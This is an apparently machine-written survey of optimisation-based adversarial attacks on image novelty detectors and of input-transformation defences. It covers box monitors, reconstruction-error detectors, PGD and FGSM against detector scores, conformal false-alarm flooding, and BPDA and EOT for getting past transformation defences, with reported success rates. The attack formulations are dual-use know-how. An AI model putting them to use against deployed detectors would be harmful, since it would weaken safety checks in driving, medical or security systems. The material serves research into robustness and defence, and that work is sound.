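# Defences against optimisation-based adversarial attacks on novelty detectors, and their measured success rates

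## Novelty detectors and the measures of attack success

A novelty detector decides whether an image belongs to any of the classes an image classifier learned in training, and rejects the image if it does not. Engineers run one alongside a classifier where a confident wrong label could do harm, as in driving or medical diagnosis. Both the classifier and the detector are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. To attack the detector, an attacker uses numerical optimisation to find a small change to an image that makes the detector accept an image from an unknown class or reject one from a known class. Some proposed defences clean or transform the image before the classifier and the detector process it, and others alter the detector itself. Researchers report the effect of these defences using several measures, and a defence can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

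### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list and has no output for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a user's selfie as a dish. The classes in the training data are known classes, and all others are novel classes.

Classifiers are often confident about novel images. Most end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, which can then serve as class probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, which turn small differences between raw outputs into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a network for handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*,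 and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

A novelty detector supplies the missing answer. It computes a score S(x) for the image x, where a higher score means stronger evidence of novelty, and compares the score with a threshold t:

- if S(x) ≤ t, accept the image and keep the classifier's label;
- if S(x) > t, reject the image as new.

Many authors score familiarity instead of novelty, which only reverses the inequalities. With a novelty score, a low threshold t causes false alarms on known images, while a high one lets novel images through. Authors commonly set t so that 95% of known images pass.

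### Three kinds of detector

The simplest scores come from the classifier's own outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest softmax probability and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. In their tests, a correctly classified picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, received a higher top probability than a photograph of an unrelated scene in about 95% of random pairs. This share of correctly ordered pairs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was only 0.85 when the known classes were handwritten digits and the novel ones were printed letters. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) illustrates why the score can fail, using a network trained on three types of clothing. The network assigned most garments of a fourth type to one of the known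 classes with a probability near 1, so the cut-off had to be as high as 0.9 or 0.99 to catch them. Related scores measure how far an image's values just before the output layer lie from the average for each known class.

Reconstruction error needs a separate network, an auto-encoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the auto-encoder on known classes only and use the difference between the image and its copy as the novelty score, for instance the sum of squared pixel differences. *Beyond the Known*, by Asad, Ullah and colleagues, describes this as the typical recent design. It relies on the auto-encoder copying novel images badly, which the training does not guarantee.

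Henzinger and colleagues proposed a third design, the box monitor, which checks the network's internal values. They run the training images through the trained network and, for those it classifies correctly, record the values of all neurons in a chosen layer near the output. A clustering algorithm then groups similar records within each class, adding groups until another one brings little improvement. For each group, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and these ranges form a box. When the network predicts a class for a new image, the monitor accepts the prediction if the image's values in the chosen layer lie inside any of that class's boxes. If the monitor covers several layers, all of them must accept.

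The plain box monitor returns only a verdict, not a score, but a score is easy to add. Henzinger and colleagues compute the factor by which a box must be enlarged about its centre to contain the new point. A threshold on that factor sets the tolerance. On handwritten digits with five known and five novel classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. The softmax cut-off is a special case of the same scheme, with one box per class on the output layer.

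### A box example in two dimensions

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which the monitored layer has two neurons and the training images of one class produce five records: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five records spans 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. Its area is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and most of that area contains no records.

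Clustering puts the first three records in one group and the last two in another. The first group's box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 1.0; the second group's runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3. Together they cover an area of 0.09, an eighth of the single box. The verdicts on four new images, all of which the network assigns to this class, then depend on the boxes in use:

| Internal values of the new image | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, each enlarged by 10% |
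|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.70) | accept | accept | accept |
| (0.70, 0.70) | accept | reject | reject |
| (0.59, 0.25) | accept | reject | accept |
| (0.30, 0.10) | reject | reject | reject |

If the third image belongs to a novel class, an attacker can get it accepted despite the two tight boxes by raising its first value by only 0.01. Known images also have narrow margins, since every face of a tight box touches at least one training record, and a slight push outwards at that point causes a rejection. The attacker cannot set internal values directly and has to find a change to the pixels that moves them. Getting a known image rejected takes only one neuron out of range, whereas getting a novel image accepted requires every neuron to be inside the same box. Shrinking the boxes makes it harder to get novel images accepted, but it also makes known images easier to push out. With one box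 per training image, the monitor would reject nearly every image it had not recorded.

### Neighbouring tasks

Research on this problem goes under several names. Yang and colleagues separate them by what counts as new and by whether the system must also name the known class:

| Task | What the system should reject | Must it also classify known images? | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | any departure from a predefined normal state, including changes of appearance alone | no | defects in one product on an assembly line |
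| Novelty detection | classes absent from training | no | six digits known, four novel |
| Open-set recognition | classes absent from training | yes | the same split, plus accuracy on the six known digits |
| Out-of-distribution detection | usually classes absent from training | yes | CIFAR-10 known, other image collections novel |

Papers define "novelty" differently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves the word for a new variety of something normal. In a system for horses, a new breed is a novelty and a zebra is an anomaly. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021), in *Hack The Box*, tie novelty detection to labelled training data and a particular classifier, which fits the box monitor well. Under the scheme of Yang and colleagues, the box monitor and its classifier together would count as open-set recognition. The choice of term matters little to an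 attacker, because each task ends in a score and a threshold, but it matters more to a reader comparing figures, because a detector that separates CIFAR-10 from street scenes may not separate six digits from the other four.

### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

An attacker can have one of three goals. A false-novelty attack makes the detector reject an image of a known class, such as a legitimate user's face at an entrance. A false-familiarity attack makes it accept an image of a novel class, such as an intruder's face. A joint attack makes the classifier pick the wrong class while the detector still accepts the image. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar point out that it is debatable whether a detector should reject an attacked image of a known class. The image is still very close to the original, which is a reason to accept it, but rejecting it would stop the wrong label from being passed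 on.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that changes of this size are not visible, and criticise earlier work for testing defences at only 1/255. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar set no budget in their optimisation attacks. They use solvers to search for the nearest image that changes the monitor's decision, and they count any such image as a success. One solver succeeded often but returned visibly noisy images, so their success rates are not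 comparable with rates at a fixed ε.

Two standard attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so as to raise a chosen quantity. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full budget, in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each. To turn PGD against a detector, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, apply it to the novelty score:

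x(k+1) = x(k) + α · d · sign(∇S(x(k)))

Here α is the step size, k counts the steps, and d is +1 for a known image and −1 for a novel one. The steps therefore raise the scores of known images and lower those of novel ones.

Computing this gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's structure and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues built a detector, ATD, with an AUROC of 0.943 on unattacked images. FGSM attacks prepared on seven other detectors lowered this to between 0.865 and 0.928, while PGD applied directly to ATD lowered it to 0.693. Part of that gap will come from PGD being the stronger method. Even with white-box access, an attack can be weak. According to *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution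 Data* (2020), gradients can be exactly zero around novel images, which leaves a gradient method with no direction to follow. Without transferred attacks, the paper's tests would have greatly overstated the robustness of some detectors.

The most important distinction in testing defences is whether the attack takes the defence into account. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes a change to the input against the undefended system, then tries it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the optimiser includes the defence and searches for a change that works despite it. A low success rate in a defence-unaware test may only mean that the attacker optimised against the wrong system. A test that attacks only one component can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The developers of OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, had tested it with attacks on the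 classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that such an attack left OSAD's detection AUROC at 0.813, while an attack on the detector itself cut it to 0.544, barely better than guessing.

### Measures, and why they do not convert

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal within the budget. Attempts should start from images that the system handles correctly, because an attack to get a novel image accepted achieves nothing if the detector already accepts that image.

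Robust accuracy is the share of known images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. In its basic form, it does not measure the detector's performance. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD's detector, the classifier still labelled 77.7% of images correctly, although detection fell almost to chance.

AUROC does cover the detector but leaves out the threshold, and the threshold decides whether an attack succeeds. A made-up case makes this plain. Suppose that before any attack all known images score 0.30 and all novel images 0.80. The attacker then moves one group or both:

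| Known score after attack | Novel score after attack | Threshold | AUROC | False-familiarity success | False-novelty success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every novel image still scores above every known one, so the AUROC is perfect, but the detector accepts every novel image. In the last row, the ranking is completely wrong, yet no novel image is accepted. Converting one measure to the other requires the threshold and the share of each group on either side of it. The measures can also diverge in experiments. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a strong PGD attack lowered the AUROC by 6.72% but doubled the share of novel images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

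An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks images worse than guessing would. Suppose an attacker alters both known and novel images and the AUROC falls to 0.05. In a random pair of attacked images, one known and one novel, the novel image then has the higher novelty score only 5% of the time, and the known image scores higher about 95% of the time, ignoring ties. The AUROC can fall this far because the attacker raises the scores of known images and lowers those of novel ones. Reversing the detector's rule would not help, because the reversed rule would fail on unattacked images and the attacker could reverse direction too. An AUROC of 0.05 also does not mean that 95% of attacks succeed, because success depends on the threshold. With a threshold low enough to reject every image, the false-familiarity success rate would be zero and the AUROC would still be 0.05.

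An attack's measured success also depends on which images the attacker perturbs. ATD's AUROC was 0.837 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only the known images, 0.862 when they attacked only the novel ones, and 0.693 when they attacked both. They note that attacking both sets in effect doubles the attacker's budget.

### Four figures for a defence

Judging a defence takes at least four numbers, for a stated attack goal and budget:

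- the attack success rate without the defence;
- the attack success rate with it, and whether the attack was adaptive;
- the share of clean (unattacked) known images that the defended system rejects;
- the share of clean novel images that it accepts.

The two success rates measure a defence's benefit, and the two clean rates measure its drawback. A system that rejects every image reduces false-familiarity success to zero but is useless. Less extreme defences can also be a bad trade-off. Suppose a defence cuts false-familiarity success from 90% to 20% but raises the rejection rate on clean known images from 3% to 25%. If 1,000 images at an entrance include 990 of legitimate users and 10 of intruders who attack the system, the defence keeps out seven more intruders but raises false alarms from about 30 to about 248. That might be acceptable at a weapons store, but probably not at an office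 building.

The fourth number is easy to overlook, but it matters because a cleaning step trained only on known classes may redraw a novel image to resemble one of them, and the detector then accepts it without any attack. Standard benchmarks do not provide the attack figures. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) observes that suites such as OpenOOD cover only natural shifts and corruptions.

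Counting rules can also distort the comparison. Henzinger and colleagues count the box monitor's rejection of a known image as a correct detection if the classifier got that image wrong. Wu and colleagues object that this mixes misclassification with novelty. Testers should therefore state whether a rejection rate on known images includes the misclassified ones. A defence step that alters every image also shifts the scores of clean images, so a threshold chosen for the undefended detector may no longer suit the defended one. If the tester sets a new threshold, all the figures for the defended system must use it.

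## What the attacks seek and how often they succeed without a defence

An attacker starts from an image x₀ and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer from the detector and the classifier. If D(x) is the detector's verdict on an image x and C(x) is the class that the classifier assigns, the attacker's problem is:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖, subject to D(x) = the required verdict and C(x) = a permitted class

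The bars denote whichever norm is used to measure the change. In *Security of Abstraction Based Novelty Detection in Deep Learning*, Hajj Ibrahim (2021) sets out three versions of the problem and lists self-driving cars, automated medicine and cybersecurity among the uses at risk. The thesis then tests a defence based on auto-encoders.

| Goal | Starting image | Required verdict | Permitted class | Example of harm |
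|---|---|---|---|---|
| False novelty | known class, accepted | reject | the original one | a car rejects ordinary road signs and keeps stopping |
| False familiarity | novel class, rejected | accept | any known class | a baggage scanner passes a new kind of weapon as a familiar object |
| Joint | known class, accepted and correctly classified | accept | any wrong one | a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit and gives no warning |

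For false familiarity, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also require the classifier's label to stay the same. Any accepted label would let most intruders in, so success rates under this condition may understate the threat.

A tester who records the size of each change can compare success rates from such a search with rates at a fixed budget ε. Suppose the smallest successful changes to four images measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. The success rate is 100% without a budget and 50% at ε = 0.03. A failed search does not prove that no successful change exists.

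### Searching against a box monitor

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tested the false-novelty and false-familiarity goals on box monitors for several small networks. Two of these networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST. One was trained to recognise two digits and treated the other eight as novel, and the other was trained to recognise three. For each network, they drew 20 random starting images and counted how often a solver found an altered image that met the conditions.

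Local search, which improves an image in small steps from its starting point, failed on the digit classifiers. Global search, which compares widely separated candidates, was much more successful. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attribute the difference to the 784 pixels in each digit, which confined local search to a narrow region around the original. The failure of local search is therefore poor evidence that the monitor is robust.

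Some of the global successes are weak evidence too, because one solver returned visibly noisy images. The best solver kept the shape of the digit and finished within minutes, while most of the others ran for 10 to 15 hours. The samples were also small. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

For the joint goal, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar trained a classifier on all ten digits and ran standard attacks on 100 images. The attacks targeted only the classifier, yet the monitor accepted most of the attacked images that the classifier mislabelled. The monitor had one tight box per class. Adding boxes made it reject more of these images, and enlarging the boxes made it reject fewer.

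The researchers then added a global search to FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, to get its output past the monitor as well. They reported 100% success on 300 images, but they had dropped the condition that the label must differ from the original. The search could therefore return a digit that the classifier labels correctly, which the monitor should accept. The search gained acceptance for all 300 images, but its joint success rate on them may be lower. The test on 100 images is better evidence for joint attacks because it counted only images with a changed label.

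### Raising one group's scores and lowering the other's

A detector based on reconstruction error gives the attacker more to work with than a yes-or-no verdict. The error changes gradually with the pixels, so the attacker can follow its gradient. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, express the attack as one quantity to maximise:

L = y · ‖A(x) − x‖

A(x) is the auto-encoder's copy of the altered image x. Like d in the PGD formula, y is +1 for a known image and −1 for a novel one. Maximising L therefore worsens the copies of known images and improves the copies of novel ones. Both terms inside the bars refer to the altered image because the detector never receives the original. The attack was weaker when Lo and colleagues compared the copy with the clean original instead.

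Attacking both groups is a harder test than attacking one, as ATD's results showed. Suppose a known image has an error of 0.30, a novel image has an error of 0.50, and the budget lets the attacker shift any error by 0.15. If the attacker changes only the known image, its error rises to 0.45, which is still below 0.50. If the attacker also lowers the novel image's error to 0.35, the known image has the higher error.

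The effect of attacking only one group can depend heavily on which group is attacked. On MNIST, with one known digit at a time, Lo and colleagues' undefended detector had an AUROC of 0.964 on clean images, 0.939 with only novel images attacked, 0.167 with only known images attacked, and 0.051 with both attacked. A likely reason is that an attack on a known image can raise the reconstruction error by adding any pattern the auto-encoder cannot copy, while an attack on a novel image has to make the auto-encoder copy an unfamiliar shape well. A defence tested on this detector with only novel digits attacked would have almost no drop in AUROC to reverse.

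The test on both groups is a worst case, and many real attackers would control only one. The result on novel images is more relevant for an intruder, who can alter their own image but not those of the legitimate users.

Reconstruction error is also used for a related task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports attacks on three such detectors. On all three datasets, the detectors' AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. All three detectors received the same altered images, which were not tailored to any one of them. The attacks worked best when the attacker used the same auto-encoder as the detector.

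Detectors that use the classifier's outputs have a different asymmetry. The maximum logit score is the largest of the network's raw outputs (logits), and a low value indicates a novel image. An attacker has to raise only one output to get a novel image accepted, but may have to lower many to get a known image rejected. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks with both goals on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, of which 20 were known and 180 novel.

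They also compared informed attackers, who know whether each image is known or novel, with uninformed ones, who apply the same attack to every image. Uninformed false-familiarity attacks pushed the median score above 99% of the clean scores but hardly changed the ranking, because the scores of known and novel images rose together. Judged by AUROC, this attack looks harmless, but a novel image with such a score would be accepted as known at any ordinary threshold. Uninformed false-novelty attacks moved scores less but damaged the ranking more, because the scores of known images fell further than those of novel ones.

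The informed case is the more realistic one for someone attacking with their own image, as that person usually knows whether it belongs to a known class. Here the results were far worse for the detector, which had an AUROC of 0.83 on clean images:

| Informed attack | AUROC after a single step | AUROC after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| False novelty | 0.34 | 0.06 |

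The two attacks in the false-novelty row had different limits, 0.04 for the single-step attack and 0.07 for the iterative one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.07 is more than twice the common limit of 8/255. Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that they used one dataset and one small network.

### Flooding the user with false alarms

Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee on false alarms, which an attacker can try to break. AdaDetect, a conformal novelty detector, judges a whole batch of inputs at once. It learns a novelty score and then compares each input with a calibration set of known examples:

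p = (1 + number of calibration examples with a higher novelty score) / (number of calibration examples + 1)

With 1,000 calibration examples, an input that scores above all of them gets p = 1/1001. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values and sets a cut-off that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all rejections. At a target of 0.1, no more than a tenth of the rejected inputs should belong to the known group on average. The guarantee assumes that the known test inputs are interchangeable with the calibration examples, and an attack breaks this assumption.

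Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, attacked AdaDetect on tables of measurements rather than images. Their practical attacker saw only which inputs AdaDetect had rejected, trained a substitute model on those verdicts, and altered accepted inputs until the substitute rejected them. Each batch held 900 known and 100 novel inputs. With one of the two attack algorithms they tried, the false discovery rates were:

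| Data | No attack | 10 inputs altered | 200 inputs altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Space shuttle sensors | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Network connections | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Mammogram features | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The other algorithm gave false discovery rates between 0.45 and 0.66 with 200 altered inputs. Much of the pattern comes from the number of inputs altered. If AdaDetect rejects all 100 novel inputs and 200 altered known ones, two thirds of its rejections are false, but with 10 altered inputs the share is 10 in 110, or 9%. The false discovery rate is therefore not the attack's success rate. On the mammogram data, AdaDetect caught about 78 of the 100 novel inputs under attack, so a rate of 0.57 corresponds to roughly 103 false alarms, which means that at most about half of the 200 altered inputs became false alarms.

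AdaDetect still caught most novel inputs during the attack, and often more than before. A fraud team would keep finding real fraud, but would have to search for it among many more innocent transactions.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from an attacker who knows the true labels and AdaDetect's settings:

false discovery rate ≤ α · (m₀ − a)/m + a · E[1/max(R, 1)]

α is the target, m the number of test inputs, m₀ the number of known ones, a the number altered and R the number rejected. The first term covers the unaltered known inputs, for which the guarantee still holds, and the second counts every altered input as a false alarm. In a simulated batch of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, the bound keeps the rate within the target for only one altered input. With 300 novel inputs, it allows up to nine.

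A method trained only on known examples was also vulnerable, and its rates rose from about 0.1 or less to between 0.41 and 0.69. Part of the weakness may lie in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which these methods share. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) finds that this procedure can lack adversarial robustness.

### Recent detectors and larger images

Newer scores have not removed the problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked five undefended detectors as a baseline for their own defence. They used PGD, the iterative gradient attack, with 40 steps against each detector's score. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over six sets of novel images:

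| Detector and its score | AUROC, false novelty, 2/255 | AUROC, false novelty, 8/255 | AUROC, false familiarity, 2/255 | AUROC, false familiarity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP: largest softmax probability | 0.684 | 0.279 | 0.578 | 0.038 |
| Energy: combines all raw outputs | 0.723 | 0.208 | 0.552 | 0.032 |
| GEN: spread of the class probabilities | 0.720 | 0.260 | 0.569 | 0.035 |
| ODIN: softmax probability after a small helpful change to the image | 0.691 | 0.248 | 0.526 | 0.056 |
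| fDBD: distance to the boundaries between classes | 0.762 | 0.355 | 0.695 | 0.179 |

A budget of 2/255, less than 1% of the pixel range, brought four of the five detectors close to chance in the false-familiarity test. At 8/255, every detector ranked images worse than guessing would. False familiarity was the more damaging goal throughout the table, but not always on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the energy score's AUROC at 8/255 was lower under false novelty (0.021) than under false familiarity (0.052). Because the more damaging goal can vary, testing a defence against only one could miss the worse attack.

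Stoica and colleagues matched each attack to the score it targeted, which matters for a fair baseline. *HALO* (2025) describes an attack that makes the softmax probabilities more or less even. This attack suits MSP, GEN and ODIN, but it is a poor match for detectors that measure distances between internal values and could make them look more robust than they are. It still substantially lowered the AUROC of one such detector.

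*TriScore* (2026) sets out a test on larger photographs, from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, using ten attacks and four networks. The attacks target the classifier, and the detector then has to tell the attacked photographs from clean ones. Much like Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar's test on 100 digits, this measures whether a detector notices attacks on the classifier, not whether it withstands an attack on its own score. Stoica and colleagues attacked the detectors' scores directly, but only on the two CIFAR collections, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels.

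## Compression, smoothing and other fixed image transformations

The easiest defence to add is a fixed operation, such as compression or blurring, applied to every image before it reaches the detector. This discards fine detail and may discard the attacker's small change along with it. Engineers can add such an operation to a finished system without training anything, whereas a denoising auto-encoder or a diffusion model has to learn what clean images look like. The success rates below all come from work on protecting classifiers. Some measure how often the classifier still finds the right class, others measure how often a separate check detects the attack, and none measures novelty detection.

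### How a transformation can erase a small change

Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few permitted values. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce a pixel value v between 0 and 1 to a depth of b bits as follows:

v′ = round(v · (2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1)

Three bits leave eight permitted values, one seventh apart. Two of them are 3/7 (0.429) and 4/7 (0.571), and the rounding boundary between them lies at 0.5. Suppose an attacker raises two pixels by 0.03, just under the common budget of 8/255:

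| Original pixel | Attacked pixel | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

Rounding removes the change to the pixel at 0.45 but enlarges the change to the pixel at 0.49 almost fivefold. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly over the whole range, a rise of 0.03 takes about 21% of them across one of the seven boundaries. Each of those pixels moves by 0.143, so the average change is still 0.03. Rounding has concentrated the attack in about a fifth of the pixels, which may or may not spoil its effect. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly designed transformation of this kind can enlarge the attacker's change.

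Bit-depth reduction suits handwritten digits much better because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. One-bit rounding has a single boundary at 0.5, so a change of 0.30 has no effect on a pixel below 0.20 or above 0.80. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit it. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey, but one-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

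JPEG compression rounds the strengths of patterns in the image instead of pixel values. The encoder converts the colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies by the same entry. With an entry of 10, strengths of 42 and 44 both come back as 40, while 46 comes back as 50. The entries are usually larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, so weak fine patterns round to zero and coarse ones are mostly kept. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) adapts JPEG as a defence by leaving out the colour conversion and optimising the table, and then retrains the classifier on compressed images.

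Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so upward and downward changes partly cancel out, but it also softens the edges of objects. A median filter preserves edges better because it takes the middle value in a small window. If eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window are close to 0.20 and the attacker has raised the ninth to 0.95, the median is still about 0.20, but if the attacker raises all nine by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03. Median filters therefore work best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, which are the attacks colour-depth reduction handles worst. A third kind of smoothing, non-local means, averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

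Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, drop each pixel with a probability of 0.5 and then look for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the first term makes z resemble the input x at the kept pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to resemblance.

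Because of the second term, the method tends to remove ripples and keep edges. For example, four neighbouring pixels with values 0.50, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.53 have a total variation of 0.09. Setting them all to 0.515 reduces this to zero and changes each pixel by only 0.015. An edge such as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, and no row with the same two ends can have less. The method is slow because it must solve the minimisation afresh for every image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

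### Early results against attackers who ignored the defence

Xu and colleagues tested their filters on eleven attacks, with 100 starting images per dataset. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the filter. The figures below are shares of images that the classifier labelled correctly, with the attacked figures averaged over all the attacks they ran on that dataset:

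| Dataset | Filter | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | none | 13.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | 1-bit depth | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 3 × 3 median | 55.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | none | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4-bit depth | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2 × 2 median | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | none | 2.8% | 69.7% |
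| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4-bit depth | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 2 × 2 median | 68.1% | 65.4% |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 median filter raised accuracy from 0% to 88% against one attack that changes few pixels, but only from 15% to 38% against FGSM, which changes every pixel.

Xu and colleagues did not recommend a filter as a defence on its own. They used several filters to build a check for attacked images, which compares the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering:

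score = the largest value of ‖p(x) − p(filtered x)‖₁ over the filters

The score ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 2, when they have no class in common. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms on clean images below about 5%, the check caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The actual false alarm rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Even though these attackers were unaware of the check, it caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10.

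Guo and colleagues used ImageNet and ResNet-50, a standard network that labels 76% of clean images correctly. Without a defence, three of their four attacks succeeded almost every time, and the fourth, FGSM, succeeded on 80–90% of images. They tried two further transformations. Cropping averages the classifier's predictions over 30 enlarged sections of the image. Quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches from clean images, so no pixel in the result comes from the attacker.

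Filtering only at test time gave 40–60% accuracy with cropping and 30–40% with total-variation minimisation or quilting. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal, partly because the original network had never met quilted or smoothed images. The next table is for retrained networks. Here the attacker had the retrained network's weights but did not know the transformation, and the average change was 6% of the image's own size in the L2 norm:

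| Transformation | Clean images | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for a change with a small L2 norm. When the attacker had only the original network, quilting withstood 80–90% of all four attacks, even at a change of nearly 8%. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defences once the attacker had the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues concluded that a good transformation should be random and have no usable gradient, which would make it hard to attack even for someone who knew about it.

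### Why the figures fell

Rounding pixel values stops a gradient attack because it leaves no useful gradient to follow. Between two boundaries, a slight change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero. At a boundary, the output jumps and no gradient exists. PGD then stalls, although adversarial images may be close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. It also occurs when a defence makes random choices, because a gradient computed for one set of choices can be wrong for the next, and when a defence runs a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

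For steps without a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real transformation g and the classifier f, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since g is supposed to return nearly the same image, the simplest stand-in is one that changes nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

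In the three-bit example, the true gradient for the pixel at 0.49 is zero. BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 0.429, and applies it to the original pixel. If that gradient points upwards, the pixel soon crosses 0.5 and the classifier's input rises by 0.143. Pixels too far from a rounding boundary keep the same rounded value, but the attacker does not need every pixel to change.

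Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker draws the random transformation n times at each step and follows the average gradient:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

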